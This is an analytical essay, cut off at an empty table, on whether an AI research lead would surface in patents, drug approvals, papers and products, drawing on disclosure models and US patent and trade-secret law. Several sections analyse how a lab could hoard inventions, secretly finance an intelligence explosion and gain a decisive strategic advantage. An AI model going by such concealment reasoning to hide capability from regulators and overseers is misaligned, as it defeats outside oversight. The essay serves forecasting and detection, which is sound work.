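# Patents, drug approvals and scientific breakthroughs as signs of an AI research lead

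## How a research lead could show in public records

Economists, investors and governments have long judged who is ahead in technology by counting public signs of research, such as patents, newly approved medicines, scientific papers and new products. These counts gained another use when artificial intelligence (AI) systems began to do research. If one company or state had AI that invented far better than anyone else's, its rivals and regulators would want to know, and a sudden surge in these public signs might reveal it. Whether they could find out this way depends on how much of an inventor's work reaches a public record, how long that takes, and how much control the inventor has over both.

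Suppose a laboratory that makes 100 inventions a year secretly starts using a new AI system in house at the start of year one, and from then on makes 300 a year. An outsider can see only patent databases, lists of approved drugs, journals and products on sale. In year one they would notice almost nothing unusual, because most of what enters the records that year dates from before the AI. A mathematical proof could appear within weeks, but only if the laboratory chose to publish it. By year three, some patents on the AI's inventions might be public, if the laboratory had applied for them. The first medicines might arrive around year ten, when rivals may well have caught up.

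The laboratory in this example has an AI research lead, meaning that its AI systems produce useful research faster or better than its rivals' systems do. Innovation output means publicly recorded results of research, such as patents, approved drugs, papers, proofs and products. An invention that its owner uses in secret therefore does not count as output, however much money it earns.

### Why outsiders look at output at all

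The laboratories have better evidence of a research lead than public records provide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) names internal productivity metrics, logs of code changes and analyses of the research pipeline as the most informative data on AI's role in AI research, and all of these are proprietary. The information that does become public comes largely from researchers with an incentive to overstate AI's contribution. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also proposes metrics for AI's role and identifies two that third parties could start to estimate from public sources: how a company distributes its computing power and how many researchers it employs. Both measure what goes into research, so outsiders have to rely on public records to judge what comes out.

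Public records may show little sign of a research lead. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 on AI that does AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement among the participants that a runaway acceleration is possible, but not on how likely it is. It adds that the acceleration could happen secretly inside companies, "with few visible effects" until the resulting systems began to operate outside. In another study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether laboratories would release models capable of AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep them internal, and 20% expected public release. The sample is small, and the study's participants also saw pressures toward disclosure, including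 the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and the industry's habit of boasting.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives reason to expect many visible results. It argues that human research effort grows by about 4% a year and AI research effort at least 25-fold, so total effort will rise sharply once the two are level, probably producing a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. This forecast concerns society as a whole and does not settle what any one laboratory would reveal. Extra effort also brings diminishing returns. In Forethought's model, research effort has to grow at least 600-fold over the decade to produce that century of progress, so an outsider who learns that a laboratory has tripled its AI effort cannot infer that it has tripled its inventions. Progress would also speed up unevenly, with mathematics, computer science and computational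 biology well ahead of fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

### The four kinds of record

A patent is a government-granted right to stop others from making or using an invention for a limited term. In return, the inventor has to describe the invention publicly, typically in an application that the patent office publishes 18 months after filing. One invention can lead to filings in many countries, so careful counts use patent families, each of which includes all the filings for one invention.

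Drug approvals are far fewer and far harder to obtain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists each year's novel drugs, meaning drugs "never before approved or marketed in the U.S.", and *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) had 46 entries by 9 October. Each drug went through years of human trials.

No agency has to approve scientific results such as papers, proofs and data sets, so researchers can publish them within days of a discovery, or never. Forethought's example of a result made with AI is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that researchers have used to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins.

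Product launches have no central register, so researchers use substitutes. Clancy's *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?* describes a study that used barcodes to identify new consumer products, mostly in grocery and drug stores. Only about 20% of the new products came from firms with patents in closely related product categories, so launches can reveal much that patent counts miss.

### Inventions about AI and inventions made with AI

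Public discussion of "AI patents" often blurs the difference between inventions about AI and inventions made with AI. *AI Inventions* (2023), from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, distinguishes the two. It has two classes of inventions about AI, one for new AI techniques, models and algorithms, and another for products with AI inside them, such as a translation device. It also has two classes of inventions made with AI, one for those that people make with AI as a tool, for instance when software selects drug candidates, and another for those that an AI makes without human input. The groups can overlap, since an AI might devise a better way to train AI.

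Counts of AI patents cover inventions about AI, so a company whose AI designed a hundred new alloys would add a hundred patents in metallurgy and perhaps none in AI. A long list of AI patents also doesn't prove that a company's AI is good at research. According to *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), a press release from the patent-data company IFI CLAIMS, Samsung filed 682 US applications for AI patents in 2025, Google filed 671, OpenAI 27 and Anthropic 7. Ranking companies' research ability by these figures would put Samsung far ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models in the world.

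A lead in one group also doesn't guarantee a lead in the other. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe thought it self-evident that AI able to do AI research would succeed at much else. Others thought it would need costly new data, or slow rounds of trial and error, before it could contribute to materials science or biomedicine. If the second view is right, a laboratory could be far ahead in AI research for some time before its lead appeared in any other field. In that situation, Toner and colleagues suggest watching the internal–public gap instead, which is the difference between the best model a laboratory uses itself and the best it offers to others.

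Even if inventions made with AI do surge, it still has to be established that a recorded output came from a particular actor's AI and not from some other cause. US patents give little help with this. The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as instruments comparable to laboratory equipment and tells examiners to reject claims in any application that lists one as an inventor. A legal commentary on Mondaq, a website for law-firm articles, notes that applicants have no duty to volunteer that they used AI, although they may need to disclose it where the facts suggest that the named person did not conceive the invention. A patent on an alloy invented by an AI therefore looks much like a patent on one invented by a good team of metallurgists. The name on the patent can also mislead, because if the leading laboratory sells access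 to its AI, the surge may appear under its customers' names.

### A formula for what reaches the record

A rough formula helps to keep the possibilities apart. It is a home-made simplification and comes from no published source:

recorded output at time t ≈ d × s × I(t − L)

I is an actor's rate of invention, in inventions per year. A share s of these inventions survives physical testing, as when an alloy holds or a molecule works. The disclosure share d is the fraction of the surviving inventions that ever enters a given public record. L is the recording delay, the time between an invention and its appearance in that record. Each kind of record has its own d and L, so a laboratory that is conspicuous in one can be missing from another.

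For the example laboratory and its patents, let s be 50%, d 40% and L two years. The value for s is arbitrary, and the value for d is on the high side of the evidence. Studies that match prize-winning or prize-entering inventions to patents generally find patents for only 10–30% of them, with one Japanese exception near 100%. Clancy thinks these figures are probably too low, but is fairly sure that inventors patent less than half of all inventions. Before the AI, the laboratory's record grows by 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20 patents a year. The table gives the yearly number after the rate of invention triples.

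| What happens besides the tripling | Year one | Year three | Year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (d = 40%, L = 2 years) | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| The laboratory cuts d to 13% for its new inventions | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The record has a delay of nine years instead of two | 20 | 20 | 60 |

In the middle row, the laboratory patents about as many inventions as before and keeps the rest secret, so the lead never shows. In the bottom row, it hides nothing, but the lead shows only in year ten, nine years after the AI started work, which is too late to be much use as a warning.

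A fall in s would also keep the record flat. If the laboratory's test benches have limited capacity, 300 ideas may yield the same 50 working inventions that 100 ideas did, and the record stays at 20. In this case the laboratory has little to conceal, because the AI has produced more ideas but no more useful research.

The outsider sees only the product of these factors. A 50% rise in patents could mean that invention is up by half, that invention has tripled while the disclosure share has halved, or that the laboratory is inventing no more than before but patenting more of its work. SoftBank, the Japanese telecoms and investment group, may be an example of the last. Mondaq's *Global AI Patent Surge*, which summarises figures from WIPO, puts the group's holding at nearly 3,000 patent families in generative AI, the largest of any company. SoftBank filed virtually all of them in 2023, and they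 became public in 2025. So many filings in a single year look more like a jump in d than in I, though the counts alone cannot prove it.

Economists met the same difficulty long before AI. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, set out a model in which research spending R yields valuable new knowledge K, which nobody can observe directly, and some fraction a of that knowledge ends up in patents P:

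K = R + u and P = aK + v

The term u covers luck and changes in how efficiently research turns money into knowledge, and v is the noise in patenting. An AI research lead would make u large, because it would produce more knowledge from the same spending. Substituting one equation into the other gives P = aR + au + v. An outsider who knows the spending R, the patents P and even the fraction a can work out only the sum au + v, and so can't separate the lead from the noise.

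### How large a rise counts as a burst

A burst is a rise in recorded output too large to be normal variation around the earlier rate, so the threshold depends on the record. BioCentury's *FDA approves seven NMEs in December* (2026) gives 55 novel drug approvals for 2023 and 50 for 2024, and the FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025* (2025) lists 46. If approvals arrived independently at an average of 50 a year, chance alone would typically move the total by about seven (the square root of 50) in either direction, so five extra drugs from one laboratory in one year would not stand out in the total.

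Looking at one company's approvals separately helps only a little because there are so few of them. A firm that averages one approval a year will have three or more in about one year out of twelve by luck. The chance of it averaging at least three a year for three years by luck is only about 1 in 260, but an outsider would have to wait those three years in addition to the time the trials took. Patents are more numerous. If they arrived independently, a rise from 20 to 60 a year would be far outside the chance variation of four or five. Companies file patents in batches, however, so the actual chance variation is larger.

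The historical data are also a reason for caution about sudden changes in patenting. In the typical study Griliches reviewed, differences in research spending accounted for about 90% of the variation in patents between firms but only about 30% of the variation within a firm over time. Patent counts were good at showing which firms did a lot of research but much worse at showing short-term changes in what that research produced, and a new AI research lead would be such a change.

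### Four tests for every record

Any record that might serve as a sign of an AI research lead has to face the same four questions.

1. Does it rise when there is a lead? It will if the lead extends to the kind of invention the record covers, and if enough of those inventions survive testing and reach the record.
2. How soon does it rise? Delays vary even within a single record. Of about 104,000 US patent applications from 1980, the patent office had granted some 65,000 by the end of 1984, and it granted another 1,400 over the following four years.
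3. Does it also rise without a lead? Griliches recounts how US statistics once showed fast-growing Japanese patenting in aircraft, at a time when Japan barely had an aircraft industry. The statisticians had counted every engine patent under both cars and aircraft, and the Japanese engines were nearly all for cars.
4. Can the leader suppress it or fake it? Suppression is often as easy as not applying for a patent and relying on a trade secret, which is valuable information that the law protects against theft as long as its owner keeps it confidential. WIPO points out that such protection has no time limit, but that rivals may work out the invention from the product. As for faking, Griliches judged the standard of novelty and usefulness for a US patent to be "not very high", and in the 1970s about two applications in three succeeded. A company with money for lawyers could manufacture a burst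 of patents much more easily than a burst of approved drugs.

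## Theory on when a leader gains by hiding its inventions

If AI made research much faster, the results should be easy to notice even without patent statistics. Forethought illustrates its forecast of a century's progress in a decade by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. On that schedule, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, people walk on the Moon by mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test comes only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

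A single leader could still choose what to release, though. The offices that keep public records also wouldn't speed up along with the research, since, as Forethought points out, many institutions run on rigid schedules. If research moved at ten times the old pace, the 18 months before a patent office publishes an application would see as much progress as 15 years did before.

### Whether skill at AI research carries over

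Even a leader that hid nothing might have few inventions to show outside AI for some time. Much of the disagreement that Toner and colleagues report on this point is about sample efficiency, meaning how well an AI system learns a new task from limited data. AI companies have plenty of data on AI research because they do it every day, but far less on how to develop a battery or a vaccine. An AI that needs many examples couldn't learn that work until someone collected them.

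The workshop participants also disagreed about serial experimentation. In many fields even the best experts can't reason their way to an answer, and have to use the result of one experiment to design the next. Suppose a new alloy takes 20 rounds of casting and testing, with a week of thinking and three weeks of laboratory work in each round. An AI that did the thinking instantly would shorten the project from 80 weeks to 60. A thousand copies wouldn't shorten it further unless they needed fewer rounds.

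Simulation can sometimes replace the physical experiment, as it already does in much of robotics, and materials scientists are starting to use automated "self-driving" laboratories. Toner and colleagues leave open how far either method will work in other fields. If both fall short, automating AI research will affect other fields only after a delay. They note that the delay could give governments time to respond.

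The two camps may disagree less than they seem to, since even Forethought expects slower gains in drug development, and few people expect a long lag in mathematics or software. The dispute matters most for fields in between, such as materials science, where experiments are slow but can be partly simulated.

### How hoarding could widen a lead

Hoarding, which means using inventions in house without publishing or selling them, could prevent a burst altogether, whereas a lag only delays it. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo 2019) set out a simple model of why a leader might hoard. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its owner take over the world. Kokotajlo argued that a project would only have to keep more secrets than anyone else to get that far ahead, even if AI progress was gradual and spread over many projects. He was answering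 people who thought it would have to invent faster than the rest of the world combined.

In the model, several projects make inventions, each at its own rate, and decide for each invention whether to make it public. A project can use everything public plus its own secrets. Since the public inventions are available to everyone, they cancel out when one project is compared with another:

lead of A over B = A's secret inventions − B's secret inventions

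In an example with ten projects, the leader makes 12 inventions a year and each of the nine rivals makes 10, so the leader makes less than 12% of the total. The table shows the position after three years.

| Who publishes | Public inventions | Leader can use | Each rival can use | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone publishes half | 153 | 171 | 168 | 3 |
| The leader publishes nothing, the rivals half | 135 | 171 | 150 | 21 |
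| Nobody publishes anything | 0 | 36 | 30 | 6 |

When the leader stops publishing, it can still use 171 inventions, because it already knew its own work. Each rival loses the 18 inventions that the leader would have published. The leader's visible output drops to zero while its lead grows from 3 inventions to 21. In reality the lead should grow faster than this, because a project with more inventions to build on also invents faster.

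Hiding inventions works this well only while rivals keep publishing. If they noticed the leader's silence and stopped publishing too, the lead would shrink to 6 and every project would have only about a fifth as much to work with. A leader therefore has some reason to disguise its silence, perhaps by publishing minor results.

Kokotajlo thought an invention could become public even when the leader gains by hiding it, through leaks, through spies, or through being sold or used in a way that makes it easy to copy. If half of the leader's secrets leaked straight away, it would be back in the first row of the table, as though it had published them. He expected leaks and spying to increase only a little even if technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, since they depend on people and organisations that would change much less. He pointed out that the Soviet Union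 had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. He also thought that a single company could keep its secrets more easily than a whole economy, such as that of Britain, which tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home. He wasn't very confident about any of this and wanted someone to study it in depth.

In the scenario he drew from the model, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the acceleration. They receive huge investments or become state property, and they keep reading everyone else's research but stop contributing their own.

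### Trade, coalitions and a conceded mistake

A leader that hides its inventions gives up the income from selling them. A rival that sells its inventions can spend the money on researchers and computing power, and might eventually out-invent the leader. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies often go years without a profit. When he wrote, DeepMind had never made one and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He thought investors, a parent company or a government could support a leading project for about five years.

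This reply is less convincing in the kind of boom he had in mind. If the economy were growing many times faster than it is now, a backer who could afford the largest project one year might be relatively poor three years later, unless the project had been selling something. A government wouldn't have this problem, because its tax revenue would grow with the economy. Long-term hoarding therefore looks more feasible for a state or a state-backed company than for a company that depends on private investors.

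In the example, each rival would have to make 24 inventions a year instead of 10 to have as many secrets as the leader, because half of what it invents becomes public and the leader can use that half too. This assumes that everything the rivals don't keep to themselves is free. Academic papers and open software are, but a rival's manufacturing process may be available only under licence, and a leader that sells nothing may not be able to afford one. If the nine rivals traded all their inventions with one another and shut the leader out, each of them could use 270 after three years, against the leader's 36. The strength of the trade objection depends on how much useful research has to be bought.

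A coalition against the leader would produce the same figures. Kokotajlo considered coalitions unlikely because he thought AI progress comes mainly from rare, talented people talking face to face, which is harder to pool than ordinary trade. He added that a successful coalition would amount to another project, which could then take a decisive lead. His claim that somebody could dominate may therefore still hold, but the original leader would have lost.

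He changed his mind for a different reason than either objection. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, which is how long a rival would take to reach the leader's current position. In the example, each rival gains access to 50 inventions a year when the leader hoards, so it would need about five months to make up the 21 it lacks.

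Now suppose that after year three everyone becomes ten times as productive. A year later the leader can use 741 inventions and each rival 650. The lead has more than quadrupled to 91 inventions, but it has shrunk in time, because the rivals now gain 500 inventions a year and would reach the leader's current total in just over two months.

Kokotajlo compared rival projects to two identical cars accelerating on the slip road to a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other and every project hoards all its research, the distance between the cars grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, and the more of the acceleration comes from the wind, the more the gap in seconds shrinks. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout the acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year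 one during the twentieth century, at least for a project that produces only a small part of the general progress. He thought a company that did around 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably still gain a decisive advantage.

The correction weakens Kokotajlo's conclusion about world domination more than it weakens the case for hoarding. If everyone in the example kept publishing half, the leader would end the fast year only about eight days ahead, compared with two months if it hoarded. Time may also be the wrong measure of the lead. When a reader suggested that dominance might depend on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky".

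### How a secretive leader could pay its bills

A company might be able to earn income and keep its best inventions secret by selling something else. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers how a company could, without telling the public, finance an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI-driven research rapidly improves AI. Its author offers the essay as a set of "takes" rather than rigorous work, and the cost estimate is accordingly rough. The plausible cost ranges from $70 million to $2 trillion, and the author uses $10–100 billion as a middle value.

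Private investors have financed projects of that size. Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell paid for Gorgon, a $54 billion liquefied gas project, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single year. Neither example shows that a secret project could raise as much, because Gorgon's backers could inspect a gas field and OpenAI's could see one of the fastest-growing products ever released.

The essay suggests other sources of money. The company could keep selling weaker models, which are cheaper to run and need less protection from theft. Or it could turn to industries where a little extra intelligence earns a lot, such as quantitative finance, either by giving firms limited access to its models or by competing with them. A government could also pay, although some officials would then learn what the project was doing.

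These ways of raising money would leave different traces. A company that sold weaker models would keep launching products, and outsiders who judged it by those products would underestimate its lead. A company that traded on financial markets might produce no innovation output, but it would have profits too large for its known products to explain. Its accounts, if it published any, would therefore reveal more about its lead than its patents would.

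The author also lists reasons why the secret might not hold:

- Training a powerful model may require contact with customers, so the company would have to offer the public something close to its best.
- Foreign intelligence agencies, particularly China's, would probably find out anyway.
- Employees become more likely to leak or blow the whistle as the development grows in importance and more people know of it.
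- Data centres and their electricity supply are hard to hide.
- The company would need fresh capital again and again, which is easier to raise in public.

The author finds these objections reasonable but not decisive, and considers a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". Most of the factors they raise would expose the effort more readily than the inventions. A satellite photograph of a data centre shows how much computing power a company is likely to have, but not what it has discovered. Of these factors, only the need for customers would force the leader to sell its capability publicly.

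### What a disclosure tells an imitator

Kokotajlo's model treats each invention as either public or secret. Real inventors can reveal part of an invention, and rivals can draw conclusions from what the inventors choose to reveal. Anton and Yao (2004) model this choice in *Little patents and big secrets*.

Two firms make the same product. One of them, the innovator, has discovered a production method that lowers its cost per unit from c̄ to c, and nobody else knows how low c is. The innovator decides whether to patent the method and how much know-how to reveal. If it reveals know-how s, its competitor, the follower, can produce at cost s. The innovator can reveal less than it knows but not more, so s can't be lower than c.

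The follower sees the patent decision and the know-how, works out how low c must be, and then either copies or stays with the old method. Both firms choose how much to produce, and the market sets the price (Cournot competition). If the follower has copied a patented method, a court may later make it pay damages. The strength of the patent, g, is the expected damages as a share of the follower's sales. If courts found infringement in half of all cases and set a royalty of 20%, g would be 10%.

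Revealing know-how hurts the innovator by lowering the follower's costs, but it also proves that the innovator's own costs are low, since no firm can reveal know-how that it doesn't have. A follower that believes it faces a strong competitor produces less, which leaves more of the market to the innovator. The best amount to reveal depends on the size of the invention.

When an invention is small, a follower would save so little by copying it that even modest damages deter copying. A weak patent then protects as well as a strong one, so the innovator can reveal everything without being copied. It also has to reveal everything, because otherwise a firm with a lesser invention could reveal the same amount and pass for a stronger competitor.

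With a medium-sized invention, copying is worth the legal risk. The innovator still takes out a patent, because the damages it can expect work like a licence fee, but it keeps part of the know-how secret.

An innovator with a large invention earns most of its profit from its own low costs. Infringement damages matter less to it, so it doesn't patent. Giving up those damages makes sense only for a firm with a big advantage, so the choice convinces the follower that the innovator is strong. The innovator can then reveal less know-how than it would have needed to with a patent.

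Anton and Yao derive exact rules for how much the innovator reveals. Let c* be the boundary between small and medium-sized inventions and c_L the boundary between medium-sized and large ones. Then:

- small invention (c at or above c*): s = c
- medium-sized invention (c between c_L and c*): s = ((1 + g)/2)c* + ((1 − g)/2)c
- large invention (c at or below c_L): s = c* − c_L/2 + c/2

Suppose, in an example that is not theirs, that the price is 100 minus the number of units sold, the old cost is 50 and g is 10%. Their equations then give a c* of about 44.6 and a c_L of about 27.3.

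| Innovator's new cost | Patent? | Cost the follower could reach | Share of the cost saving revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | Yes | 47, but it stays at 50 | 100% |
| 35 | Yes | 40.3 | 65% |
| 10 | No | 36 | 35% |

If the innovator in the bottom row chose a patent and followed the rule for medium-sized inventions, it would collect about 75 in damages. But it would have to reveal enough for the follower to reach a cost of 29, and its total profit would be about 1,455, compared with 1,495 under secrecy. The difference is less than 3%, so a small factor that the model leaves out could reverse the decision.

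The result also depends on weak patents. Large inventions can go unpatented only if g is below one third, and when patents are nearly perfect, every innovator patents and reveals everything. The model fits improvements in production methods best. It has only two firms, the follower does no research of its own, and patents cost nothing. Anton and Yao mention that an innovator who withholds part of an invention also risks losing it, because under US law a follower that later makes the same discovery might patent that part.

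Even when its invention is large, the innovator in this model reveals some know-how without protection to impress its competitor. Anton and Yao suggest that Ford did this between 1913 and 1915, when it let journalists write at length about its moving assembly line. One series of articles became a 440-page book, which still left out some of what was needed to make the system work. Ford may have wanted competitors to see that they couldn't match its costs. Conference talks, papers and surprisingly cheap licences would be clearer signals than the absence of a patent, which outsiders can easily overlook or take to mean that the invention didn't qualify for one. An AI laboratory in the same position might boast about a breakthrough and publish just enough to be believed.

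### Why other models give the opposite result

Mosel (2011), in *Big patents, small secrets*, changed some of these assumptions and nearly reversed the result. In his model, patents cost money, inventions have to meet a minimum standard, and a patent can protect its owner where secrecy fails. Firms then keep small inventions secret, use both methods for medium-sized ones, and patent the most important.

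The result for large inventions depends on the assumption that a rival may discover the same thing independently. *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (Mosel, 2012) shows this by combining both views in one model. Secrecy is useless against a rival that has already made the same invention. If both firms apply for a patent, each has an even chance of getting it, and that chance is worth a lot when the invention is large. Patent fees explain the other half of the reversal, because small inventions may not earn enough to cover them.

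The effect of simultaneous discovery can be calculated. Let φ be the probability that the rival has made the same invention and δ the expected damages as a share of the copier's sales, the quantity that Anton and Yao call g. Without patent fees, and as long as the rival would copy a patented invention, Mosel's innovator prefers secrecy if the new cost, as a fraction of the old one, is below

2 / √(1 + 3δ + δφ/(1 − φ)) − 1

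The more likely a rival is to have the same invention, the larger the invention has to be before the innovator gains by keeping it secret. With δ at 10% and a 10% chance that the rival has it, the innovator keeps secret every invention that cuts costs by more than about 25%. The threshold rises to 31% if the chance is 50%, and to 65% if the chance is 90%.

In Mosel's model both firms have the same chance of success, but an innovator that has already succeeded needs to consider only its rival's chance. An actor with a large AI research lead would expect that chance to be low, at least for inventions that its rivals' AI couldn't yet make, and this is when secrecy is most attractive. As rivals caught up, it would have more reason to patent. A burst of patents from a previously quiet laboratory could therefore mean that its lead was ending.

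The 2012 model also limits the reversal. When patents are weak, firms keep both the smallest and the largest inventions secret and patent those in between. Mosel found the same pattern in survey data from small European firms. Firms would patent an invention that cut costs almost to zero only if patents were very strong. With φ at 50% and no fees, expected damages would have to be at least 75% of the copier's sales. So for the biggest inventions, Mosel's conclusion is fairly close to Anton and Yao's unless patents are strong or rivals are very likely to have made the same discovery.

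The kind of competition also matters. Jansen (2010), in *On Competition and the Strategic Management of Intellectual Property in Oligopoly*, studied inventions that a firm must reveal entirely or not at all. In the model, firms that compete by choosing how much to produce tend to patent their big inventions and hide the small ones, while firms that compete on price do the reverse. Anton and Yao's firms also choose quantities, but they can reveal part of an invention, and they hide the big ones. Because the results depend so much on the assumptions, an outsider can't use theory alone to judge whether a firm that hasn't patented an invention lacks one.

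### What each model predicts for the public record

The predictions differ enough that an outsider could look for evidence of each.

| Model or view | Leader's patents | Other public signs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Rise in many fields after the publication delay | Mathematics and software first, medicines much later | The leader publishes and sells as before |
| Sceptics in Toner and colleagues | Rise in AI, flat in experimental fields | Better AI products, few new materials or drugs | Other fields need new data or slow experiments |
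| Kokotajlo | Fall towards zero | Papers dry up too | Rivals keep publishing and backers keep paying |
| Anton and Yao | Cover minor inventions, miss major ones | Talks, partial publications, cheap licences | Patents are weak and nobody else has the invention |
| Mosel | Cover medium-sized inventions, and major ones if patents are strong | Few patents on minor inventions | Patents cost money and rivals may make the same discovery |

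The formula in the previous section treated the disclosure share d as fixed. In Anton and Yao's model, d depends on the size of the inventions, so a lead can lower it even if the leader's policy doesn't change. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 inventions a year, keeps the 10 large ones secret and patents the other 90. With better AI it makes 300, of which 200 are large, and patents the other 100. Its patents rise by only 11%, although its inventions have tripled. To notice the lead, an outsider would have to check whether the patented inventions could explain the improvement in the laboratory's products and costs.

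Kokotajlo's hoarder would be harder to recognise, because a laboratory that has run out of ideas also stops publishing. Spending might distinguish the two, since a stalled laboratory would eventually struggle to pay for more computing power and researchers, whereas a successful hoarder would want as much computing power as it could get.

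## What the law makes an inventor reveal

In the previous section's models, a firm decides how much to reveal. In practice, the law limits that choice, but less than one might expect. Hardly any rule requires inventors to publish simply because they have invented something. Disclosure is instead a condition of getting something they want, such as a patent or permission to sell a medicine. A leader that can earn money without either can stay silent until its rivals catch up. Most of the rules below are American, and some work differently elsewhere.

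### What a patent application gives away

Section 112 of the US Patent Act requires a patent application to explain the invention fully enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use it. The application also has to include the best method the inventor knows, but since 2011 a court can't cancel a patent because the inventor left that out. A firm can therefore keep its best furnace settings for an alloy secret without a court cancelling its patent, as long as a competent metallurgist could still make the alloy from the description.

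The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) keeps a patent application confidential for 18 months from the earliest filing date on which the applicant relies, then publishes it. The office reprints the rules in *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*, a chapter of its examiners' manual. Many applicants begin with a provisional application, a placeholder that lasts 12 months and that the office doesn't publish. If a firm files a provisional application in January 2027 and a full application that relies on it in January 2028, publication is due in July 2028, six months after the full application.

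An applicant has several ways round the 18-month rule:

- It can withdraw. The office doesn't publish an application that is no longer pending, so a firm can apply, watch its rivals for a year, and then drop the application and keep the secret.
- It can file only in the United States. If it certifies at the time of filing that it has not applied and will not apply in any country that publishes after 18 months, the office publishes nothing until it grants the patent. An applicant that later files abroad after all has 45 days to tell the office, which otherwise treats the US application as abandoned.
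- It can black out part of the text. If its foreign applications describe less than the American one, it can ask the office to publish only what they have in common.

If an American firm files only at home, the patent office examines the application in confidence, and the firm can wait to see whether it would get a patent before deciding whether to go public. If the office rejects the application and the firm gives up, the filing stays confidential. But the firm has no patent in Europe, China or Japan, and once the American patent appears, anyone there can read it and use the invention.

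For most commercially important inventions, giving up foreign patents would be a serious loss, so the 18-month rule is fairly dependable for patent families that cover several countries. American inventions with no foreign counterpart can appear much later. Searching only international families for a burst of inventions would miss some, but the recording delay would be predictable.

### What a trade secret protects

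In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers business, scientific and technical information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also be valuable because other people don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. The European Union adopted a similar definition in a directive the same year. The owner doesn't have to register the information or pay a fee, and can sue if someone steals it, bribes an employee for it or breaks a promise to keep it confidential.

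Neither law gives the owner a monopoly. Both allow a competitor to make the same discovery independently or to reverse engineer a product, which means studying it to learn how it works or how it was made. Contracts can restrict reverse engineering by customers, but a firm that sells to the general public can't rely on them.

This is why trade secret law has such different effects on factory processes and products, although it covers both. A rival that buys a new battery can cut it open and measure what is in it, but one that buys ordinary steel made with a fifth less energy learns very little about the furnace. Some processes do leave telltale impurities or a distinctive crystal structure in the product, but a firm can test for such traces before selling it.

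Some inventions about AI are easier to keep secret than others. If a company offers a model over the internet, customers see its answers but not how it was trained. If the company lets people download the model, they can examine the model itself, though much of the training method still stays hidden. Inventions made with AI vary just as much. A chemist can identify the molecule in a new medicine, but a cheaper way of making an old medicine might stay secret for decades.

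How long a secret lasts therefore depends on how soon someone else finds the same thing. A laboratory whose AI is three years ahead might expect about three years of protection for inventions that only such an AI could make. If the laboratory sold access to that AI, customers might find the same inventions in weeks, and trade secret law would give it no claim against them.

### How sales can cost a firm its patent

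US law prevents a firm from using a process in secret for ten years and then, when a rival comes close, patenting it for another twenty years of monopoly. Celanese, a chemical company, made the artificial sweetener Ace-K by a secret process in Europe and sold it in the United States. It applied for patents on the process with a filing date of September 2016, and later accused a Chinese competitor, Jinhe, of infringing them. In *Celanese International Corporation v. ITC* (2024), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, ruled the disputed patent claims invalid because Celanese had been selling the sweetener more than a year before that date. The sales invalidated the claims even though nobody could have learned the process from them.

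The rule dates back to at least 1829, when the Supreme Court reasoned in *Pennock v. Dialogue* that letting inventors profit from a secret invention and then patent it would reward those slowest to share their discoveries. In *Metallizing v. Kenyon* (1946), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an inventor "must content himself with either secrecy, or legal monopoly."

Celanese argued that Congress had changed the rule in 2011, when it rewrote the patent statute to refer to a "claimed invention" that was on sale "or otherwise available to the public". The company had sold a sweetener, not the process for making it, and the public had learned nothing about that process. The Supreme Court had already rejected much of this argument in *Helsinn v. Teva* (2019), which concerned a drug for nausea caused by chemotherapy. Helsinn had agreed to supply the drug to a marketing partner that promised to keep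 the dosage confidential, and the Court held that even a confidential sale counts as putting an invention on sale. The Federal Circuit applied the same reasoning to secret processes.

The rule applies only to the firm that did the selling. In *W. L. Gore v. Garlock* (1983), the same appeals court held that one company's secret commercial use of a process did not stop an independent inventor from patenting it. A firm that keeps its process secret could therefore see a later inventor patent it.

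Section 273 of the Patent Act gives such a firm a defence that lets it keep using the process if it used it commercially in the United States, in good faith, at least a year before the patent's owner applied for the patent or publicly disclosed the invention. Purely internal commercial use counts. The firm has to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, so it needs good dated records. It can't sell the defence separately from the business that uses the process, and the defence generally doesn't work against patents on inventions made at universities.

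European law is more lenient toward a company that sells a product but keeps the process for making it secret. Under the European Patent Convention, an earlier sale counts against an application only for what the sale made available to the public. A company that has spent years selling a material that doesn't reveal how it was made can, in principle, still patent the process in Europe if nobody else has applied first.

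### A secret process, year by year

Suppose an American firm's AI designs a process that halves the cost of making a common plastic. The firm starts production and sales on 1 January 2027 and keeps the process secret. No test can distinguish its plastic from everyone else's. In January 2030 a rival discovers the process independently and applies for patents in the United States and Europe.

| Date | What the firm keeps | What it loses |
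|---|---|---|
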